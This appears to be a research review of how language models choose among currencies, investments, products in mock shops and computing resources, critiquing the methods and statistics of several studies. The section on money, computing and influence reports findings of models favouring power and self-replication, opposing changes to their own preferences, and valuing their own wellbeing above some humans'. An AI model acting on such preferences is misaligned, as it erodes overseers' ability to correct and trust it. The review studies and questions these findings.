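Eleven of the twelve models scored lower on reflexivity than on independence, although Buchanan and Foster call independence the weakest of the six tests. The correlation between the two scores is only about 0.24 across the twelve models, which is weak support for their suggestion that the two failures are closely related. Gemma 2 9B divided its picks between identical portfolios fairly evenly (0.797 on reflexivity) but reacted strongly to an extra option (0.327 on independence), so correcting for labels probably won't remove the effect of adding an option.

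*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) supports that view with a different task. It tested Jev, a commercial decision model, on sorting banking customers' questions into categories. Adding one category to the list changed the model's top choice for 5–6% of the questions, and adding a near copy of an existing category changed it for 15%. On contested questions, the figures were 14–16% and 31%. Replacing the category names with neutral ones such as "Option 37", while keeping the descriptions, didn't reduce the effect. Accuracy was 0.855 with the original list and between 0.853 and 0.861 with an added category, so an overall score can hide many changed answers.

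The added category mostly took probability from the category it resembled, which is the reverse of the decoy effect in people. If models treat money the same way, the number of similar options can determine which one a model picks most often. Suppose a model picks USDC 60% of the time and Bitcoin 40%. The researcher adds USDT, another dollar stablecoin, and it takes half of USDC's share. Bitcoin is now the most common answer at 40%, against 30% for each stablecoin, even though the model still picks a dollar stablecoin 60% of the time.

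This change violates independence because the odds between Bitcoin and USDC have moved, but it is sensible for a chooser who considers the two stablecoins interchangeable. The standard formula would instead give Bitcoin 25% and each stablecoin 37.5%, as if adding a second stablecoin made stablecoins more attractive. A low score on independence is therefore clearly an error only when the extra option is useless, as in Buchanan and Foster's test.

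### What the list leaves out

A list of options affects the result most when it omits one that models would often choose. Stablecoins were the most common answer to the Bitcoin Policy Institute's open questions about payments, but the models in Wu's experiment couldn't choose them because they weren't among its eight instruments.

The omission matters most for Wu's agent frame, in which Bitcoin's average rank was 1.20. Of the eight instruments, an independent program could hold only Bitcoin and Ethereum without a bank, broker or other intermediary. Bitcoin's rank shows that models put it ahead of the other seven for such an agent, but not that they would put it ahead of a stablecoin, which a program can also hold by itself and which doesn't swing in value against the dollar. If a stablecoin were added and always ranked first, Bitcoin's average rank would fall to 2.20.

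Wu uses the agent frame to explain why Bitcoin's low rank as reliable money differs from the institute's findings. This explanation fits the institute's answers about saving, most of which were Bitcoin, but not those about payments and settlement, where the institute's models preferred stablecoins under the same kind of role. Wu could easily test the explanation by running the eight frames again with a ninth instrument.

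An open question avoids the problem of missing options, but it favours the options that the model generates most readily. A model may leave out Treasury bills because it rejected them or because it never considered them. Asking the open question first and then offering the most common answers as a menu would help distinguish these possibilities.

### The same menu in another format

Changing the layout of a menu can alter a measured preference as much as changing the model. Buchanan and Foster repeated their experiment on the seven models with published weights in two other formats. One was a compact list with almost no surrounding text, and the other used neutral synonyms, such as "select" for "choose". The portfolios stayed the same. Their measure of risk aversion, $\beta$, is zero for a chooser who cares only about the mean return:

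| Model | Original | Compact list | Neutral synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |

All the estimates are positive, so the finding that these models are risk-averse holds across formats. The comparison between models is less robust. Buchanan and Foster emphasise that $\beta$ varies nearly fourfold across models, but the estimate for Llama 3.1 8B alone varies by a factor of 60 across formats. It is the second most risk-averse of the seven models in the original format and almost risk-neutral in the compact one. The estimates for Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 8B barely change.

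*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* has the most thorough test of format. Its researchers, at Rethink Priorities, took the price list for the gamble between 20 tokens and nothing, again with 50 answers per question, and varied everything around it:

- the order of the gamble and the sure amount
- the answer format (multiple choice, free text or JSON, a structured format for data)
- the presentation, with all eleven sure amounts in one conversation or each in its own
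- the wording, with 37 structural versions that change how the prompt expresses the odds, lays out the options or addresses the model, in styles from legal jargon to a game show
- the context, with 31 semantic versions, of which 30 add a sentence such as "It is a Tuesday" and one adds nothing

The variants listed in the appendix add up to only 31 structural versions, so the paper's count of 37 may include some it doesn't describe. Some versions also change more than they should, so even a model with a firm preference could reasonably respond to them. One adds that the model's goal is to maximise its tokens, which gives a cautious model a reason to take more risk. Others describe the round as crucial or convert the tokens into computing credits.

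The table below gives the spread of the certainty equivalent, in tokens, so a lower number means a more stable model. The first column is the standard deviation across repeated answers, and the others give the largest difference between versions:

| Model | Repetition | Order | Answer format | Presentation | Structural | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.950 | 0.431 | 1.459 | 0.860 | 0.907 |
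| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0.022 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0.185 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

In these figures, Claude Opus 5 is the least stable of the four models, with the largest spread in every column. Showing it the sure amounts together instead of separately moved its certainty equivalent by about 1.5 tokens, or 15% of the gamble's average value. The paper's text describes it as "substantially more stable" than the others, but this is probably a misreading of the table, because the paper later lists only the other three models as almost perfectly stable.

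The zeros are also less perfect than they look. For the structural and semantic versions, the researchers left out the 20% of estimates that varied most. The sure amounts also rise one token at a time, so a zero means only that any change was too small to detect with this grid.

### A preference or an arithmetic rule?

OpenAI's models have become more stable and closer to risk-neutral over the generations. The Rethink Priorities researchers tested fifteen of them, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, in up to three sizes per generation. Among the full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, the closest to neutral this grid can show for a model that takes the sure amount at a tie. The spread between formats mostly shrank, and larger models were more stable than smaller ones.

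The smaller models moved toward neutrality less steadily. The nano series became more cautious at first, falling from 8.97 in the GPT-4 generation to 7.06 in GPT-5.4, and then recovered. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of neutrality.

The researchers suggest that both trends occur because newer models calculate the expected value and follow it. A 50% chance of 20 has an expected value of 10, so the model takes any sure amount above 10 and refuses any below. The calculation gives the same answer whether the choice is shown in a table, written in legal jargon or set on a Tuesday. A looser judgement about whether the gamble seems worthwhile could vary more with the wording.

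The older models' results fit this explanation, because they were closer to neutral when they could write out their reasoning and when they saw all the sure amounts together, both of which make the calculation easier. But the ability to calculate can't be the only difference between older and newer models. In the paper's more realistic scenarios, most of the older models also calculated the expected value correctly but then based their choices on other details. The newer models differ mainly in choosing the option with the higher expected value.

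Models can also be stable when they follow a rule other than expected value. In some scenarios, falling below a stated threshold had a drastic consequence, such as a bridge closing. Models were cautious there, and rewording moved their switching point by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the scenario stated no consequence and the model had to decide how bad a low outcome would be, the point moved by 0.15 to 0.24. The researchers tentatively conclude that a model is stable when the situation points to one clear rule, whatever that rule is.

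A model that reliably follows expected value has a preference in the operational sense, but the stability of its choices is evidence of little more than that rule. The tokens have no use outside the game, so the model has little except the numbers to base its choice on, and a calculator would do equally well on the test. The same researchers found that the rule doesn't extend to every gamble, since GPT-5.6 Sol became cautious when the stakes were millions of dollars.

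Menus are more informative when expected value doesn't settle the choice, as when a sure 10 tokens and the gamble are worth the same on average. If a model takes the sure amount in every order and format, something other than expected value is guiding it, even if that is only a rule for breaking ties. If it takes whichever option comes first, it has no preference between them. No formula settles a choice between Bitcoin and a stablecoin either, unless the prompt supplies forecasts and a goal. Near-perfect stability on token gambles is therefore no evidence that the same model's choice of money would be stable.

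### Reducing the effects

The most important remedy for order bias is to repeat each question with the options reversed. GYROval's review concludes that this is the only workable remedy for models that return text without probabilities, because the alternative, a statistical correction, needs the probability of each label. The same review finds that telling a model the order is random doesn't remove the bias. Two options have two possible orders and three have six, so a researcher can run them all. Wu's eight instruments have 40,320 possible orders, and each model was given ten random ones per frame. A set of eight orders that puts every instrument in every position once would balance the positions exactly. Researchers should also publish the results for each order, since the average can hide the bias.

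Replacing "Bitcoin" with a neutral label such as "Instrument 5" tests whether a model reacts to the name, and replacing A and B with random labels tests whether it reacts to the letter. With either change, the model can still react to an option's position or to the other options in the list, as the experiment with Jev illustrates.

Testing a preference in several formats shows whether the result comes from the model or from the format. Wu checked the ranking result with pairwise choices, and Gemma 3 27B again preferred every traditional asset to Bitcoin. This supports the ranking result, but only for one of the nine models.

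A "none of these" option lets a model reject all the options. Without it, a model that considers all eight instruments unsuitable for an autonomous agent still has to put one of them first. A separate "no preference" option would record indifference directly, so an indifferent model wouldn't have to choose by option letter. Adding either option may change the odds between the others, so the experiment should be run with and without them.

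The order of the options can also change how often a model refuses to answer. In one scenario from Rethink Priorities, the model chooses how many decisions it may make without human review. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option did. If the researchers had dropped the refusals, 90% of the remaining answers would have come from one order, and reversing the options would no longer have balanced out the effect of order. Reporting refusals separately for each order shows this imbalance, but not whether the model itself refused. The researchers attribute these refusals to a safety filter that gives no reasons, so a missing answer may not be the model's choice.

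## What do models choose among investments, goods and computing resources?

In some choices among investments or goods, one option is plainly better, unlike in a choice between Bitcoin and a stablecoin. Buying the cheaper of two identical kettles shows competence, but picking a red kettle over a blue one at the same price is a matter of taste. A model could make either choice 90% of the time, so a researcher has to know whether one option is better to tell if that rate reflects competence or taste.

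### Shares with balanced evidence

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, tried to balance the arguments for buying and selling a share so that neither answer was better. They chose 427 companies that had stayed in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, for five years. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented reasons to buy and to sell each company's shares, such as a new quantum-computing service from Microsoft, each with a predicted price change of 5%. Six other models then read equal numbers of reasons on each side and answered "buy" or "sell". The models answered ten times per company, with the reasons in random order.

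The score for each company is

$$\pi=\frac{|N_{\text{buy}}-N_{\text{sell}}|}{10}$$

If a model buys a share nine times and sells it once, the share scores 0.8. Averaged over companies, the scores were:

| Model | Lowest sector | Highest sector | Largest quarter of companies | Smallest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
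| Qwen3 235B | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.38 |

A model that answered at random would score about 0.25, because ten random answers rarely split evenly. A model that leaned 70 to 30 on every share would score about 0.42. GPT-4.1 scored roughly that, while Llama and DeepSeek were far more one-sided.

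Lee and colleagues conclude that most models favour large companies, but their score can't show this because it is an absolute value, which doesn't distinguish buying from selling. A share scores 0.8 whether a model buys it or sells it nine times out of ten, so DeepSeek's 0.86 for the largest companies may include many shares that it consistently sold. They suggest that models have read more about famous companies and hold firmer views of them, which would fit the scores even if the models didn't prefer large companies.

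The differences between sectors are also less certain than they look. For each model, the researchers picked the highest and lowest of 11 sectors after seeing the scores, then tested the gap between them. With 55 possible pairs, the largest gap will often look significant by chance. Of the four gaps they report as significant, only Llama's could remain so after a strict correction for the number of pairs. The size result is better supported, since four size groups make only six pairs and three of the four significant gaps remain significant after the same correction.

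A further test did record the direction of each model's preference. One side's reasons were based on momentum, the view that recent winners will keep rising, and the other's on the contrarian view that fallen shares will recover. Each view supported buying equally often. All six models favored the contrarian view, and the gap was statistically significant in four of them. It was 40 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for DeepSeek. Qwen had the largest gap, at 68 points, but its p-value was much higher than DeepSeek's. This may be because Qwen bought very rarely, since the method counts only decisions to buy. If the significance test compared the results with an even split, Qwen's figure comes from only about nine decisions.

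Even if a model clearly favors one kind of investment when the evidence is balanced, the choice may reflect a forecast of returns rather than a preference. A model trained on text saying that fallen shares tend to recover will predict a higher return from them, and an investor who cared only about money would act on the same prediction.

### Evidence that points one way

Lee and colleagues then strengthened the case against each model's usual choice. Models nearly always reversed their decisions when they read only opposing reasons, but they did so far less often when they read three opposing reasons and two supporting ones. This was especially true of Llama and DeepSeek. In another version, the two sides had equal numbers of reasons, but the opposing ones predicted a larger price change. Even when the supporting reasons predicted a 5% change and the opposing ones predicted 15%, most models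 reversed less than 60% of the time.

If a model usually buys a stock, but is given reasons to expect a gain of 5% and others to expect a loss of 15%, selling is the better answer on the evidence given. To buy anyway, the model would need its own grounds for expecting a gain of more than 10%. The researchers describe continuing to buy as confirmation bias. That is plausible, but a model with a well-founded view of a company could reasonably discount a few unsourced claims.

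They also warn that reasoning models could just compare the numbers, so their answers would reflect an ability to calculate instead of bias. An investor needs that ability in the unbalanced case. But a model that passes this test may still lean one way when the numbers cancel out, so the two results should be reported separately.

Models can also defer too easily to other people's opinions. *Fin-Bias* (2026) gave them long analyst reports and found that their investment decisions moved significantly towards the analyst's rating when the report included one. The benchmark also covers fake opinions, and its results challenge the assumption that larger or more advanced models reason more independently. Following a real analyst's rating can be sensible because it may contain information, but following a made-up one is an error. A model can't easily avoid that error if it has no way to check the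 rating.

### Whole portfolios

When models may name any investment, they repeatedly choose familiar ones. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) found that seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, consistently favoured particular products such as Apple shares. A model shows a bias towards Apple only if it recommends a larger share than a fund that tracks the whole market would hold. Such a fund already holds a lot of Apple, which is among the largest companies in the world, so an equal share for every company is the wrong comparison.

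In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025) asked 32 models to build portfolios for 64 investor profiles, which differed in attitude to risk, home country, interest in sustainability, gender and investment experience. The researchers judged the advice generally suitable because the models considered important characteristics when deciding how much market risk each investor should bear.

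*Using GPT-4 for Financial Advice* (Fieberg, Hornuf and Streich, 2023), an earlier study of a single model, reached a similar conclusion with more reservations. It found that GPT-4's portfolios suited investors' circumstances but favoured their home country and hardly changed with the length of the investment. The portfolios' past risk-adjusted returns matched those of a professionally managed portfolio. This is weak evidence of skill, because GPT-4's training data probably included information about which investments did well in those years.

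Other studies are less reassuring. Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025) argue in the subtitle of *Biased Echoes* that models reinforce investment biases and increase the portfolio risks of private investors. *One Advisor for the Whole World* posed the same portfolio problem in 21 countries, using each country's language. The advice was nearly uniform and depended more on the model than on the country, even though the explanations referred to local conditions. The models also ignored the household's assets and debts when the prompt stated them. This is a failure of competence, but models can fail in this way and still do well on suitability, because recommending fewer shares to a cautious investor is much easier than working out what a mortgage implies for a portfolio.

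Wu had Gemma 3 27B divide a budget among nine instruments for 324 fictional investors. On average, it put 22.3% into cryptocurrencies, including 8.5% into Bitcoin. The same model preferred every traditional asset to Bitcoin as money, which is consistent with this allocation because an investor with that view can still hold a little Bitcoin to spread risk.

The choice of instruments may explain much of the 22.3% share for crypto. Three of the nine were Bitcoin, Ethereum and the stablecoin USDC, so if USDC counts as crypto, a model that split the money evenly would have put 33% in crypto. The profiles also included hyperinflation and capital controls, which make crypto more useful than it is to an ordinary saver. Still, 33 of the 108 low-risk investors got more than 15% in crypto. That would be poor advice if most of it was Bitcoin or Ethereum, but easier to defend if most of it was USDC.

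### Products in an online shop

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models shop in a mock online store, in more than 80,000 trials. Each agent had two product pages open and was told to put the best product in the cart. It could click, scroll and switch between the pages, but it read only the pages' code and saw no pictures.

The researchers used software that edited the shop's pages before they reached the agent. It could change a price or add a nudge, a line of text meant to steer the choice without removing any option. One of the ten nudges called the product a best seller, and another said that Wirecutter, a product-review site, had made it its top pick. The main experiment used 50 pairs of similar products, with each nudge on the first product, on the second or on neither, for a total of 1,500 trials per model. They then repeated the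 experiment with pairs that had equal ratings, and again with pairs that had equal ratings and prices.

They report each result as a marginal effect, which is how much one feature changes the chance that the agent picks a product while the other features stay the same. To estimate it, they compare the two products within each trial. Let $y$ be 1 for the product that the agent buys and 0 for the other, $r$ be 1 for the higher-rated product, and $c$ be 1 for the cheaper one. In a simplified form,

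$$y_1-y_2=\beta_r(r_1-r_2)+\beta_c(c_1-c_2)+\text{other features}+\text{error}$$

Anything that the two products share, such as their category, cancels out.

In an invented example, an agent buys the higher-rated product 95% of the time when it is also the cheaper one, and 75% of the time when it costs more. The agent buys the other product in the remaining trials, so the gaps between the two products are 90 and 50 points. Then $\beta_r+\beta_c=90$ and $\beta_r-\beta_c=50$, so the rating has an effect of 70 points and the price has an effect of 20. The formula that Cherep and colleagues fitted also lets the features interact, so a rating can matter more in some trials than in others.

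An effect is therefore the gap between two purchase rates. The largest effect of ratings was 81.2 percentage points, for OpenAI's o4 Mini. With everything else balanced, this means o4 Mini bought the higher-rated product about 91% of the time and the other about 9%. The table gives effects in percentage points for six models and for people. A negative number in the last column means the agent favoured the product it saw second.

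| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, ratings equal | Nudge | Nudge, ratings and prices equal | Seen first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4 Mini | 81.2 | 12.4 | 55.5 | 8.5 | 38.5 | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 | 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 20.4 | 37.2 | 55.9 | −9.2 |
| GPT-4o | 33.8 | 31.9 | 53.1 | 30.7 | 62.1 | −10.0 |
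| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 88.8 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | – | 9.9 | – | 4.0 |

Llama 4 Maverick favoured the cheaper product by 93.2 points when the ratings were equal, a larger effect than any that ratings produced. GPT-4.1 Nano favoured whichever product it saw first by 88.8 points, and by 92.7 when ratings and prices were equal, so its purchases show almost nothing about what it values in a product.

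Cherep and colleagues suggest that many agents apply simple rules in order, comparing ratings first and then prices if the ratings are equal. Nudges matter most when products match on both. The size of a difference matters surprisingly little. Once a product was clearly cheaper, lowering its price further only modestly raised its chance of being chosen, whereas a shopper weighing price against quality would respond to how much money was at stake.

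The agents had reacted to the price itself when they favoured the cheaper products, because the preference largely disappeared after the software made the displayed prices equal. If they had favoured those products for some hidden quality that goes with a low price, they would have kept buying them.

The human baseline comes from 30 people who made 50 decisions each. Only the effect of the nudges was statistically significant, so the other human figures are rough. Even so, people are very unlikely to be nearly as sensitive as the most sensitive agents. A stronger response isn't always worse, though, since buying the cheaper of two similar products with equal ratings is usually sensible.

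The nudges also mix useful information with empty promotion, so an average over all ten can't measure how gullible an agent is. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" halves the price per item for anyone who wants two, and "cannot be returned" describes a real drawback, but "limited edition" gives almost no information about quality. Similarly, one of the published traces includes a pair of headphones with a 70% rating from only two reviews. An agent that lets such a rating decide a purchase is making a statistical mistake.

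Instructions override these default preferences. In a smaller test with six models, a sentence saying the user distrusts experts nearly eliminated the effect of the expert nudges. A sentence saying the user highly values expert advice made the agents follow the nudges almost every time and largely ignore price and rating.

### How many of one thing for another

Prices and ratings come with numbers attached. Mazeika and colleagues wanted to compare things that have no common unit, such as lives in different countries. They started from the utilities they had fitted to pairwise choices, this time with each good in several quantities. For each good $X$ they then fitted a curve to the utilities of different quantities $N$:

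$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X$$

Because utility is linear in the logarithm of quantity, going from one unit of a good to ten adds as much utility as going from ten to a hundred. The exchange rate between two goods is given by the quantities at which their utilities are equal.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that saving $N$ lives in country A has the utility $0.5\ln N+1$ and in country B $0.5\ln N-0.15$. One life in A is worth 1. To match it, $N$ lives in B must satisfy

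$$0.5\ln N-0.15=1,\qquad \ln N=2.3,\qquad N\approx10$$

The exchange rate is ten lives in B for one in A. If each utility has a variance of 0.5, the model would choose one life in A over one life in B in about 87% of answers.

The rate depends heavily on how steep the curves are. If both curves were half as steep, with $a=0.25$, the same gap between the countries would give a rate of about 100 to 1. A much weaker preference, with the model choosing A's single life in only 72% of answers, would then give a rate of 10 to 1. A high rate can therefore mean that a model strongly favours one group, or that it favours the group slightly and barely responds to the number of lives.

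Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some people. The researchers interpret these exchange rates as signs of deeply ingrained biases and a degree of selfishness. They add that the model may deny favouring any country when asked directly.

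Their case for treating the utilities as values rests on more than the rates. The largest models had cyclic preferences in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. So the utilities fitted to forced choices also predict free answers to some extent.

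These results don't establish whether GPT-4o values lives at these rates. The prompt presents each option as an observation about the world, so a model may judge everything the observation suggests about a country, including how common such a rescue is there, and not only the life in question. Asking the model to decide which patients receive a treatment, with all other details equal, would test more directly how it values lives.

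The researchers tested whether the utilities depend on how the questions are presented. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, they varied the language, spelling, phrasing and option labels, and placed the questions inside long software-engineering logs. The rankings correlated strongly throughout. This supports the overall scale but not necessarily the exchange rates, because the list ranges from an asteroid disaster to a free kayak, and these extremes keep the correlation high. If the utilities have a standard deviation of 1.5 and a translation randomly shifts each good's utility by about 0.3, the correlation would still be about 0.98. But the gap between two goods would typically change by 0.42, which in the example above is enough to multiply or divide the exchange rate by 2.3.

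They also claim that models forced to choose between options express indifference by always picking the same letter, "A" or "B". As evidence, they show that averaging over both orders of the options makes the fitted utilities predict new choices better. However, averaging would also improve the predictions if the letter bias were just an error, as it may be in some of Buchanan and Foster's portfolio choices.

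### Money, computing and influence for the model itself

The same list of outcomes includes things a model might want for itself. In some, "you" receive $10, $500,000 or a cloud storage account with 10 terabytes of space. In others, "you" become chief technology officer of Google or a fry cook at McDonald's. To look for power-seeking, Mazeika and colleagues scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI, and separated coercive power, which relies on physical force, from other kinds. They then correlated the scores with each model's utilities.

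The models moderately favoured non-coercive power, and larger models did so no more than smaller ones. Larger models generally disliked coercive power strongly, though a few capable ones favoured it. The models' preferences also correlated moderately with outcomes in which the AI copies itself or similar systems, with correlations above 50% for some models. Larger models were more opposed to futures in which their preferences had been reversed. The researchers call the work on replication preliminary and say that the results don't show current models resisting changes to their values.

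A correlation with power is hard to interpret, because people generally want powerful positions. A model that ranks outcomes by how attractive they sound to people would put the job at Google above the job at McDonald's without seeking power. A fairer test would compare equally attractive outcomes that differ only in how much control they give.

Another problem is that models may read "you" in the options as a person. The list also includes a horse and a furnished apartment in New York, which a program can't use. To rank them, a model probably has to imagine itself as a person or ignore whether it could use them. If it does the same with $500,000, its answer shows how much people like money rather than how much the model does. The study's test of patience, in which models chose between $1,000 now and a different sum up to five years later, doesn't settle this because both options are money.

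There is even less evidence about computing resources. In the Bitcoin Policy Institute's study, 86 answers proposed pricing in energy or computing units, but that doesn't show that a model wants either. The gambles for GPU cores measured attitudes to risk, and Mikaelson and colleagues used a cut in GPU capacity only as a penalty. None of these tests measures how much money or influence a model would give up for more computing power.

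A model's choice between computing resources and cash may not show which it values more if it can exchange one for the other. Suppose a GPU-hour costs $2 and a model can choose between 1,000 GPU-hours and $3,000 in cash. Cash is the better choice even for a model that wants only computing power, because it buys 1,500 GPU-hours. To measure a preference for computing power, the researcher would have to rule out buying and selling, and then vary whether the model has a task that needs the extra capacity. If the model chose the GPU-hours only when a task required them, it would be treating them as a means to complete the task.

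### Separating competence from taste

Shares, goods and computing resources all allow both kinds of choice, and a small change to the options can turn one into the other:

| Options | A choice with a better answer | A choice without one |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Reasons predict a 5% gain and a 15% loss | Reasons predict a 5% gain and a 5% loss |
| Goods | One of two equal products comes with a second one free | One of two equal products is a "limited edition" |
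| Computing | 1,000 GPU-hours, or cash that buys 1,500 | GPU-hours or influence, neither of which can be traded |

As models become more capable, they should agree more on the choices in the middle column. If they also agree on the choices in the last column, competence can't be the reason, and shared training text is a more likely explanation.

A steady choice in the last column doesn't prove that the model likes the option itself, because the model may believe something about the options that the prompt doesn't state. With shares, a researcher can check this by asking the model for a price forecast in a separate conversation. If the model buys the shares it expects to rise, the forecast explains the choice. If it keeps buying Apple while forecasting a better return from another company's shares at the same risk, something other than the forecast is influencing the choice.

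A researcher can also measure how strong a taste is by making the favoured option gradually worse. A shopper who likes red kettles might pay $2 extra for one but not $20. This method is harder to use with the agents in the shop, because they responded much more to which product was cheaper than to how much cheaper it was. A model like that may switch to the blue kettle when it is one cent cheaper, or keep choosing red at any price, and neither result would show how much it values the colour.

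## Do models from different developers and generations choose differently?

Models from different developers often choose differently in the same scenario, but models from the same developer can differ just as much. In the Bitcoin Policy Institute's scenarios about money, Anthropic's models chose Bitcoin in 68% of their answers on average and OpenAI's in 26%. The institute also reports the flagship models of four developers separately:

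| Developer | Bitcoin, average of its models | Flagship | Bitcoin | Stablecoins | Fiat and bank money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 68% | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.6% | 16.3% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek | 52% | – | – | – | – |
| Google | 43% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 37.7% | 56.7% | under 3% |
| xAI | 39% | Grok 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 3.6% |
| OpenAI | 26% | GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% | 37.7% |

GPT-5.2 chose ordinary money in 37.7% of its answers, compared with 8.9% across all 36 models. Anthropic's models chose Bitcoin more often than the other models did on average, and without them Bitcoin's overall share would fall from 48.3% to about 38%.

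### Do more capable models prefer Bitcoin?

The institute supports its heading "Smarter Models Prefer Bitcoin More" with results from four Claude models. Bitcoin's share rises from 41.3% for Claude 3 Haiku to 82.1% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 89.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 91.3% for Claude Opus 4.5.

The series includes only four of the 12 Anthropic models the institute tested. Those four chose Bitcoin 76% of the time on average, compared with 68% for all 12, so the other eight must average about 64%. One of the eight, Claude Opus 4.6, chose Bitcoin 76.6% of the time, less often than the earlier Opus 4.5. Another, Claude Haiku 4.5, has a Bitcoin share of at most 63%, because the judge couldn't classify 93 of its 252 answers, whereas the older Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 82.1%.

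Most of the rise also happens in one step, between the two oldest models. The difference between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.5 is four answers out of 252. The fall from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is larger, at 37 answers, but each scenario has nine answers, so changes in as few as five scenarios could account for it. The series also moves from Anthropic's small Haiku models to the larger Sonnet and Opus, so model size changes along with generation.

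If capability drove the preference, a developer's flagship should choose Bitcoin more often than its other models. This is true for Anthropic and xAI but not for Google and OpenAI. GPT-5.2 chooses Bitcoin about as often as GPT-5 Mini, an older and smaller model that chooses it 17% of the time. In the institute's later round with 13 newer models, Bitcoin made up a smaller share of the savings answers than in the original study, although the mix of developers had also changed.

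The institute accepts that intelligence can't explain the differences between developers. Its claim about capability therefore depends mainly on one old, small Claude model that chose Bitcoin much less often than three later ones did.

Wu gives Grok 4.3 as a counterexample. It leads a benchmark of expert cryptocurrency tasks, yet in the experiment with eight frames it gave Bitcoin an average rank of only 4.6 as reliable money. However, a single model is weak evidence, and in Wu's experiment with names and attributes, Grok ranked Bitcoin higher than seven of the other eight models did.

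### Is Claude unusually favourable to Bitcoin?

The nine models in that experiment largely agreed on which instruments make reliable money. Wu measured their agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). W was 0.92, which means the average correlation between pairs of models' rankings was about 0.91. Without Claude Opus 4.7, W rises to 0.96.

Models can disagree widely about one instrument even when W is high. Nearly all the models ranked cash near the top and shares and real estate near the bottom, which is enough to make their overall orders similar. They disagreed most about Bitcoin, whose average rank was 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.7, 4.2 for Grok 4.3, 4.6 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and between 5.1 and 6.3 for the other six.

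Claude Opus 4.7 was also the only model to rank gold first; the other eight ranked cash first. It seems to favour scarce assets in general, not the name "Bitcoin". Claude gave an instrument with Bitcoin's profile an average rank of 2.9 in all three conditions where the instrument was labelled with a number or an invented name.

But this leaning largely disappeared when Wu changed the list of instruments. In the smaller test, where balances at PayPal and Alipay replaced shares and real estate, the same model gave Bitcoin an average rank of 6.6 as reliable money. The two balances could push Bitcoin down by at most two places, to 4.6, because they replaced instruments that Claude had ranked below it, so Claude must also have reordered the six instruments that both lists share. Wu adds that in the experiment with eight frames, Claude's view of Bitcoin as reliable money was unremarkable.

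Claude's enthusiasm for Bitcoin is clearer when the question is about investment. Wu reports that its high rankings were concentrated in the investment frames, and the smaller test shows the same for a long horizon. These are Bitcoin's average ranks over five repetitions:

| Model | Reliable money | Store of value | Best to hold for 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 1.0 |
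| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.0 | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| Mistral Large | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 7.0 | 7.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 7.0 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 7.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 6.8 | 5.8 |

Wu considers the pattern a trait of the Claude family because the two Claude models behaved alike, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did the same and Mistral Large came close, so the pattern isn't specific to Claude. Google's two models, though of the same generation, are at opposite ends of the last column. A researcher who tested only one of them could conclude that Google's models favor Bitcoin as a long-term holding or avoid it, depending on which model they tested.

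In both studies, when Claude differs clearly from other models, it is usually more favourable to Bitcoin. But the studies differ on how far apart the developers' models are. In Wu's agent frame, which is closest to the institute's scenarios, all nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, put Bitcoin in the top three every time. In the institute's study, OpenAI's models chose Bitcoin in only about a quarter of their answers.

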